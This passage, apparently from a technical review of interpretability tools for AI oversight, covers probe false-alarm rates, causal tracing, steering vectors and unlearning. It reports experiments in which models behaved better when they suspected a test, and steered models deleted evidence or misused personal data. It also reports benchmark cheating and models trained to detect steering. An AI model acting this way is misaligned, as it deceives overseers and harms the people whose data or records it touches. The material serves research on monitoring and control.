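On short requests, the selected Gemini probe had a catch rate of 91.42% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The illustration below applies these rates to invented failure rates, except for 50%, which is the low end of Goodfire's range for reward hacking.

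| How common the failure is | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% |

At the lowest rate, 10 million requests would include 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 70,000 false alarms, so reviewers would read about 770 flagged requests for each attack they found. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would miss more attacks.

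A second detector helps more than a stricter threshold. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checks everything the probe flags, with the error rates it had on short requests, and the two detectors make independent mistakes. About 210 false alarms and 84 attacks would remain, so 28% of the final alarms would be correct. However, 16 attacks would get through, up from about nine. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a harmless question about computer security may trigger both detectors for the same reason.

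To find incidents like the Mythos 5 attack, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe, so the first scan had flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. These were text searches, but a monitor that reads activations would also leave millions of transcripts to review if it flagged a similar share. Using an NLA on just 50 tokens from each of the 9.2 million transcripts would produce about 230 billion tokens of description, so it makes sense only for the few cases that remain after checks that use less compute.

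Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms because nobody reviews what the first stage doesn't flag. An earlier Anthropic search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, which staff identified only in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators.

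## Whether an explanation shows where to intervene

A component that represents a behavior does not always control it. Turning down a feature for flattery in a model's activations may therefore not make the model flatter less. Zou and colleagues, for example, found that their most accurate probe direction hardly changed what the model wrote. How often such interventions fail depends partly on how the investigator found the component and partly on what the change has to achieve.

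### Testing one fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate a form of activation patching called causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves every activation. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial representations of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
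3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the activation at one token and layer with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. The researcher repeats the third step for every token and layer.

A simple formula gives the share of the lost probability that each patch brings back:

restored effect = (patched probability − corrupted probability) ÷ (clean probability − corrupted probability)

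If one patch raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.6 (an invented figure), its restored effect would be (0.6 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65. Hase and colleagues copy activations from five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so a large effect identifies a region of the network rather than a single layer.

In ablation, the researcher instead starts from the clean run and switches off one component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average output on other prompts. The fall in the probability of "Seattle" shows how much the answer depended on that component.

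Patching can show that an activation carries enough information to restore an answer lost in the rest of the run. Ablation can show that the model needed a component even with everything else intact. Both are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show an effect on the output. But each result applies to a particular comparison. If the researcher had replaced "the Space Needle" with "the Eiffel Tower" instead of adding noise, patching would have tested which activations distinguish the two landmarks, and the result might have been different.

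### Backup components and unnatural activations

Ablation can miss a component that matters if another one takes over its function. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Given the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...", one group of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) promotes "Bob" as the next word. If a researcher weakens these heads, backup heads compensate.

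Suppose two attention heads can each supply an answer, but the backup acts only when the main head fails. Switching off either one leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal the mistake, but researchers can't try every combination. The 13 heads in Erramilli's GPT-2 experiments have 8,192 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same study, has 784 heads.

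Tests can also mislead in the other direction. A zeroed output or a noisy landmark may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and these may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the fact. Disabling similar components for comparison helps detect this. Erramilli switched off eight Qwen heads that seemed to help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and then eight control heads from the same layers. The table shows how much each change reduced the model's preference for the right word, measured in logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities.

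| Type of ablation | Selected heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| Replace output with its average | 3.454 | 0.170 |
| Set output to zero | 4.080 | 0.528 |

The effect of the control heads tripled when Erramilli used zeros, which suggests that zeroing does some general damage. The selected heads had a far larger effect than the control heads under both methods, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of method.

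### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The designers of ROME, a 2022 editing method, chose which layer to edit by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones, so their work is now mostly of historical interest as a test of particular tools. But researchers have returned to the question it raised in later studies.

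They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and measured the restored effect at each layer. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as moving the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (new probability of false answer − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

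If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best where the restored effect was largest. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between restored effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the success of edits at almost every layer tested is also a reason to doubt that the location matters. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one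 layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness. They repeated an earlier experiment in which probes selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding simple steering vectors at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

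Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. Editing the random heads worked about as well as editing the selected ones, and both worked about as well as editing the whole model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well as the whole-model edit, though none of the five had high probing accuracy. The earlier difference came from the simple steering vectors, which were far from the best edits available.

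Researchers often confirm an explanation by changing the component it identifies and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Given these results, a successful change is weak evidence for the explanation unless an equally well-designed change elsewhere in the network fails. The same condition applies to Zou and colleagues' argument that a reading of a network's internal state deserves more trust if it can also be used to control the network.

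### Detecting a concept and steering it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, score methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering with them. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, including some that used the same word in another sense. For steering, a language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score combines the ratings:

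steering score = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ concept rating + 1 ÷ instruction rating + 1 ÷ fluency rating)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets a zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
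| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The top four methods detect concepts almost equally well, but the steering score for prompting is nine times that of the linear probe. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well each one detected a concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

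*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) mentions one reason, from research on brain imaging, which is that a classifier's weights may reflect more than the signal it detects. Suppose that flattery raises the first entry of an activation by 1, while the length of a reply raises both entries by the same varying amount. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of length. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second entry, which flattery leaves unchanged. Subtracting the average activation for ordinary replies from the average for flattering ones gives (1, 0), provided that both kinds of reply are equally long on average. The best direction for reading flattery therefore differs from the best direction for adding it, even though flattery has a single clean direction in this network.

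Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found the same gap with ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, in four models. Their probes classified every test sentence correctly, but steering with them took large changes to the activations and often made the text repetitive. Of the tools that used the models' internals, the most successful were the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into word scores, and a version of it with an extra trained step. These two got the topic into roughly 50% to 60% of replies while keeping the text about as coherent as usual. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than either tool.

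The topics gave these lenses an advantage, because each was a word or phrase and the lenses work with the model's vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French. They also found that the SAE feature directions were almost at right angles to the lens directions, even where both methods succeeded. As with the random attention heads, several unrelated changes could produce the same behaviour.

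### Choosing features by their effects

Some researchers think AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are because it used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that track what a model has read from features that affect what it writes. One feature fired on the word "primary", but strengthening it had little effect until the model began repeating "school". Another feature's firing pattern gave no hint of its effect, but strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

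A short test distinguishes the two kinds of feature. It gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," strengthens the feature and checks whether the words associated with it become more likely. Keeping only the features that passed raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 at those layers, so part of the gain over the benchmark came from other differences between the experiments. The improved averages also exclude features that failed the test, so they are little help to an operator who needs one of those concepts.

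Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags people gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, did in AxBench, though usually less well than prompting. They had also used Arad and colleagues' test to choose features, but dropping it made only a modest difference. Poor labels therefore seem to explain some of the earlier failure. But choosing features by correlation still has limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering.

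In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later features can help predict its effect. They found two features that fired on similar text about the colour green and promoted similar words. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The first was connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to features for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore predicted that the second feature would matter when they asked for green's code. When they suppressed it, the model gave the code for blue instead.

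They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group's features by how likely they were to affect the answer. In the table, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
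|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, though the researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike. Connections helped, but Opus 4.7 still made many mistakes, and the result is preliminary because the test included only ten groups.

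The method could matter more in an audit, where an auditor with limited time could use features' connections to decide which feature to test and monitor first. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened.

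### When an estimate is good enough to act on

Even a feature or probe that tracks the right thing can lead to a poor decision. Erramilli studies this first in a control loop, in which software repeatedly reads a model's activations and edits them until the reading reaches a target. If the readings and their targets are linear, the true error at the end is:

remaining true error = remaining reported error − starting mismatch − (response mismatch × reported error removed)

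Error here means the target minus the current level. The starting mismatch is the true level minus the reported level before any edit. The response mismatch is 0 if the true level moves as far as the reported level, −0.5 if it moves half as far and −1 if it doesn't move.

Suppose a probe correctly measures a flattery level of 2 and the operator wants 0, so the error is −2. The software edits the activation until the probe reads 0. If the response mismatch is −0.5, the remaining true error is 0 − 0 − (−0.5 × −2) = −1, so the model's true flattery level is 1 even though the probe reads 0. If the response mismatch is −1, the true level remains 2, as in the earlier two-number case, where the edit stopped the alarm without reducing the flattery.

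The formula also shows that the reading only has to be right at the starting point and along the directions in which the software can move the activation. Errors elsewhere don't affect this loop, although they could still matter to someone who uses the same probe to look for failures.

Transformers aren't linear, so Erramilli tested the formula on small two-layer ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual final errors and gave the right direction in 96% of conditions. The formula may not work as well in a large language model. To calculate the response mismatch, Erramilli also had to make small edits and measure their effects, because a more accurate reading of the unchanged model would not have supplied that number.

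Erramilli then studied one-off decisions about which GPT-2 heads to switch off so that the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice" would fall by a set amount. One predictor added up the effects of individual heads. Another also allowed for interactions between groups of heads, such as the main heads and their backups. On new combinations, allowing for interactions cut the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395 logits. Yet the combinations chosen using this predictor missed the target by 1.015 logits on average, compared with 1.016 for the simpler one.

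The problem was that both predictors estimated the average effect over many prompts. Suppose the target is a drop of one logit. Switching off one set of heads produces exactly that drop on every prompt, while switching off another produces no drop on half the prompts and a drop of two logits on the rest. Both average one logit, but the second set misses the target by one logit on every prompt.

Erramilli therefore trained a predictor to estimate the size of the miss directly. With a target of one logit, its choices missed by 18.5% less than those of a predictor trained on averages, and by 10.9% less than leaving the model alone. But with a target of half a logit, they missed by 46.2% more than leaving the model alone. Even if a predictor ranks interventions well, the one it ranks highest can be worse than doing nothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, estimating the miss directly reduced it by 8.9% compared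 with predicting averages, and intervening was usually much better than doing nothing.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes testing interventions on six points:

- whether they can reach the desired behaviour
- whether reversing them reverses the effect
- how the effect changes with strength
- whether feedback can guide them to a chosen level
- whether unrelated behaviour stays the same
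- whether they work on new inputs

None of the six tests measures how accurately a component detects a concept, so an overseer with an excellent detector may still need to run all six before using the same component for control.

### Changing an answer and removing its source

An operator who only wants a different answer may not need to know how the model produced the original one. On AxBench and in most of Bhalla and colleagues' tests, prompting beat interventions that used the model's internals. Editing random attention heads could also work as well as editing carefully selected ones. A precise location seems to matter more when the operator wants to remove knowledge so that nobody can recover it.

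Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Edits in the places it selected often did no better than updating the whole model. The researchers got better results by editing the layers where a model retrieves a fact, which come before the components that turn the fact into an answer. To find these layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes at different layers and looked for the point where the probes suddenly became better at identifying each athlete's sport.

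Edits at those layers held up better when the researchers asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half came back. Guo and colleagues suggest that an edit to the later components may block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through others. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer, so a location that made no difference in their tests could still matter for removing a fact permanently.

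It is hard to test whether an unlearning method changes the weights that store a fact, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen in advance. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others, using a score on which 0.5 means no difference. On email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it had largely stopped the model from giving the addresses. When the researchers specified which weights a much simpler method should change, it removed the addresses about as well, and fewer came back after further training.

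Knowing the location did not always help, since the best existing method was just as resistant for phone numbers and driving licence numbers. The experiment shows the value of knowing the exact location, which no current interpretability tool provides. Still, together with Guo and colleagues' results, it gives a reason to improve tools for reading models, even if operators can already change a model's answers without such tools.

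Explanation depends on intervention more than the reverse, because checking what a component does requires intervening in test runs, both on that component and at other locations for comparison. Permanently removing a memory requires locating it reliably and changing the weights, but Boglioni and colleagues warn that a model may not store a memory in any one place. They suggest that developers might do better to confine sensitive data to chosen weights during training than to search for it afterwards.

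## Whether steering activations gives dependable control

An operator can steer a model without knowing what causes an unwanted behaviour, which makes steering useful in an emergency. But a steering vector that works on the prompts its designers tried may have the opposite effect on others, or change behaviours they didn't mean to change.

### Adding, removing and capping a direction

In the usual notation, steering replaces an activation h with

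h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. When v is the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, whatever the sets have in common roughly cancels out. Any accidental difference between them stays in v. The layer matters too, because an early layer may not have computed the concept yet and a very late one leaves few layers to act on the change. Engineers usually try several.

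Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even where the concept was absent. Projection and capping depend on what is already there. Let u be v rescaled to length 1, and let s = u · h be the amount of the concept in the activation. Projection removes all of it, while capping removes only the excess over a limit c:

projection: h′ = h − s × u

capping: h′ = h − (s − c) × u if s is above c, and otherwise h′ = h

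The table shows what each method does to three invented values of s.

| Method | s = 0.5 | s = 3 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 every time | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting a fixed amount of a concept from every activation can push activations that contain little of it to values the network may never produce by itself, while still leaving a lot of the concept in activations that contain much more. Capping the amount instead leaves activations below the limit unchanged, so it should do less damage in ordinary conversations, but someone has to choose the limit.

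A stronger steering vector has more influence on the model's output, but it weakens the other information in the activation, including information about the question and grammar. This happens partly because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and k times as long, rescaling shrinks the original activation to 1 ÷ √(1 + k²) of its former size. The layer still receives 99.5% of the original signal at k = 0.1, but only 71% at k = 1 and 32% at k = 3.

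Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the same trade-off. Weak steering had negligible effects, and strong steering made the model incoherent. The researchers found usable strengths by trial and error, and long conversations needed a lower strength than single prompts. They also used a classifier to discard garbled replies. They wrote that the field needs more systematic methods for this.

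### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

That experiment is probably the best case for using steering for oversight. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, researchers can try to remove the suspicion and see what changes, since asking the model won't settle the question.

Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, including four that had become more active on safety tests as training went on. One of those four had the label "Fake or suspicious content". The remaining four vectors each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each vector at every token.

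The main test had 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model the chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. A second test checked whether the model would sabotage research, and a third was about financial crime.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
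| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was due, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, the model emphatically refused to do so and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector representing testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

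The change suggests that an unspoken suspicion had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or made it worse at reasoning.

The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength, to check whether any strong disturbance would have the same effect. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 total attempts. This is good evidence that the highest misalignment rates were not just the result of damaging the model. The lowest rates are much less informative because a 1% rate on the honeypots is a single prompt, and the sabotage test used only 50 prompts.

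The size of the effect is also uncertain. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths to "maximize observable effects" without much loss of coherence. If those effects included misbehaviour, the 9% partly reflects the tuning. The comparison with random features is still valid because they were steered at the same strength, but 9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

The researchers also checked the features without steering. They took ten replies to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, because too many of the final version's replies mentioned testing. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to influence the model's natural behaviour, but only a little.

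The researchers also suppressed the vectors in longer conversations, where another AI model played the user and tried to provoke misbehaviour. When they suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" vector, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on personal data marked as off limits, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In most of the added misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions, and Anthropic saw no sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own.

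### What a perfect score is worth

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on the honeypots. How much that says about real use depends on how often the model suspected a test:

measured rate = (share of prompts with suspicion × rate with suspicion) + (share without suspicion × rate without suspicion)

Suppose the model suspected a test on 80 of the 100 prompts and never misbehaved on those. Only the other 20 prompts provide evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that misbehaved on 10% of such prompts would still have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without misbehaving. If it suspected a test on some of those 20 without saying so, the score is even weaker evidence.

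Steering lets researchers estimate how often a model would misbehave if it did not recognise a test, but only for a model whose activations they have changed. The vectors Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 may also have mixed the idea of a test with the idea of good behaviour, so that suppressing one would suppress both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its prompts and features did not refer to ethics, but it could not rule it out. It concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. A suspicion of being watched might remind the model of its principles, so this dependence need not involve a plan to deceive.

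Anthropic also found the comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat reassuring, because that model misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. The difference between 9% and 11% on the honeypots could easily be chance, but the difference on sabotage is far too large to be. Steering had a stronger effect on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. This suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests.

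Researchers can test the method on a model whose unobserved behaviour they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering it towards real use reduced the type hints, as it should have. But a habit planted by training on a narrow task may be easier to turn off than caution a model has learned across all its training. The paper's own test model is more realistic in some ways, because it works outside coding, infers from the prompt that it is being tested, and was discouraged during training from mentioning this in its reasoning.

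A check that takes less compute is to measure how well a steering vector separates tests from ordinary prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses the vector as a linear probe, averages its scores over each prompt, and calculates the AUROC on a dataset not used to build the vector. It then compares layers by how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. This finds the layers that carry information about testing, but it treats an AUROC of 0.1 the same as one of 0.9, and a vector that scores tests lower than ordinary prompts might steer the model the wrong way. Even a high AUROC would not show that the vector steers well, as *AxBench* found for other concepts.

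### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with weaker results. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it is in tests. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also protect the model in real use.

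Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. Developers could, for instance, measure whether the same direction is active during real attempts at misuse. He also reports that steering made Opus 4.6 say less about tests but had less effect on its unspoken awareness. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean either that awareness matters little or that the steering didn't remove it.

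The trend since then is unclear. AllThings.How, a technology website, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model before fully resolving the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

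Counting how often a model mentions tests has become less informative. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports that such comments are about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but attributes this more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a change in reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

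Anthropic reports a measure based on the model's internals for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

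cheema's complaint is that the system card says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results. This is a clear case in which reading and intervention answer different questions. The readings estimate how often awareness shapes a choice. To learn what the model would have chosen otherwise, somebody has to remove the awareness and run it again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

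Suspicion is easier to add than to remove, since a prompt can add it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) began a task with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated much less than any other model on the benchmark the task came from, at about 10% overall compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of that apparent honesty may have come from suspicion that it was being tested. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the sentence was tried in only one environment, but a drop of that size deserves a follow-up with steering.

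### One vector, many prompts

Anthropic could tolerate an erratic steering vector because it wanted to know whether misbehaviour was possible. An operator who steers a public chatbot needs the vector to work in nearly every conversation, and studies suggest that ordinary steering vectors are not that reliable.

In 2024, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* measured the effect of steering on each input separately. On some datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the multiple-choice answer that matched the concept was "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B", rather than on the concept itself.

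*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to build steering vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effects varied widely and were often the opposite of what was intended. No type of prompt was clearly best.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose flattery raises one entry of an activation by 3 on medical questions but lowers it by 1 on legal ones. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average difference is +1. Subtracting that average from the activation makes the chatbot flatter users less on medical questions and more on legal ones, but the overall score still improves.

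Braun and colleagues found a warning sign that engineers can check in advance. Each pair of contrasting examples gives its own difference vector, and the cosine similarity of two such vectors measures how far they agree:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, as in the medical and legal example. Steering worked better when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two sets of examples were well separated. An engineer who finds little agreement among the differences could therefore abandon the vector before any user encounters it.

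Better examples may not make an unreliable steering vector work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also compared vectors produced from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The paper concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour. Where no single direction describes the behaviour well, control probably requires several directions or a change that depends on the input.

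Side effects on safety are harder to screen for because they can come from vectors that seem unrelated to it. For example, an operator might suppress the "Fake or suspicious content" vector to stop a chatbot doubting genuine documents. In Sonnet 4.5, this also made the model more willing to misuse personal data, which an operator would not expect from the label. Operators also can't assume that a side effect in one model will appear in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering models' awareness of tests changed their safety behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model.

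*AxBench* showed that prompting is often the better choice when an operator only wants to change a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning also outperformed most steering methods in that benchmark. The case for steering is stronger when a prompt would defeat its own purpose. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may well make it suspect that it is, and fine-tuning the suspicion away would mean testing a model with different weights from the one the developer plans to release.

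### Models that notice or recover

Models may be able to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes how researchers trained seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect steering and name the concept involved. The best model detected steering in 95.5% of cases with concepts absent from its training, and raised no false alarms on unsteered controls. The models' success with other kinds of steering vector depended closely on how similar those vectors were to the training vectors.

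After being trained to detect steering, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to it on a set of factual questions. Even without steering, their rate of compliance with harmful requests in a standard test also rose by 22 percentage points.

The researchers trained these models specifically to detect steering, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary model would. But they do matter for the experiments on evaluation awareness. Few people other than testers steer models, so if a model detected the vector Anthropic was using to suppress its suspicion of a test, the vector would itself be evidence of one.

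Models can also recover from steering without any such training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models steered towards irrelevant concepts sometimes return to the question in the middle of an answer, while the steering continues. A control experiment, in which the researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves, suggests that a model starts to correct itself largely in response to the text already written. How the model then stays on topic still needs explaining.

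This helps if the steering was a mistake or an attack, but it is a drawback if the operator was trying to correct a fault, because a short test could succeed and the fault could still return later in a long answer. Operators would have to test steering over whole conversations to detect this.

### Turning steering off, and leaving it on

Steering's clearest advantage for oversight is that an operator can weaken it, or stop it at once by setting α to zero, without any new training. If a vector causes problems in one part of a service, the operator can remove it there and keep it elsewhere.

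Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows both the convenience and the danger of steering. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company announced it would, in a narrow set of cases, alter users' requests and steer the model without telling users, to make it less helpful for developing frontier AI models. After strong protests, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, and users who trigger the safeguard now visibly get an older model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that the safeguards it first described have since changed.

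People could object because Anthropic had published the plan. If the steering had been secret, a user who received a poor answer could not have told whether the model lacked the ability, had made a mistake or was under someone else's control. An outside evaluator could not have told either, and might have underestimated the model's abilities.

Hidden steering can mislead the operator too. If a chatbot flatters users in 2% of 10,000 daily conversations, a steering vector that prevents nine tenths of these cases cuts them from 200 a day to 20. Suppose the next version of the model is three times as prone to flattery, and the vector works just as well on it. Users would then see 60 cases a day, so complaints would stay well below their original level and the operator would have little reason to investigate the worsening fault.

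Operators can reduce this risk by running an unsteered copy of the model on a sample of conversations without showing users its replies, though this takes extra computation. They can also put a probe at a layer before the one they steer, where steering can affect the probe's readings only through the words the model has already written. A probe after the steered layer may read activations that the vector has made look harmless.

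Capping makes a warning even easier, because it acts only when a reading passes the limit. The software can count these events, and a rise in the count would show that the model is producing more of the unwanted concept, even if no user notices. A fixed vector gives no such signal because it acts on every token. Neither method removes the fault from the weights, so the fault returns in full if another team uses the same model without the steering software.

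## Whether editing weights removes a failure or hides it

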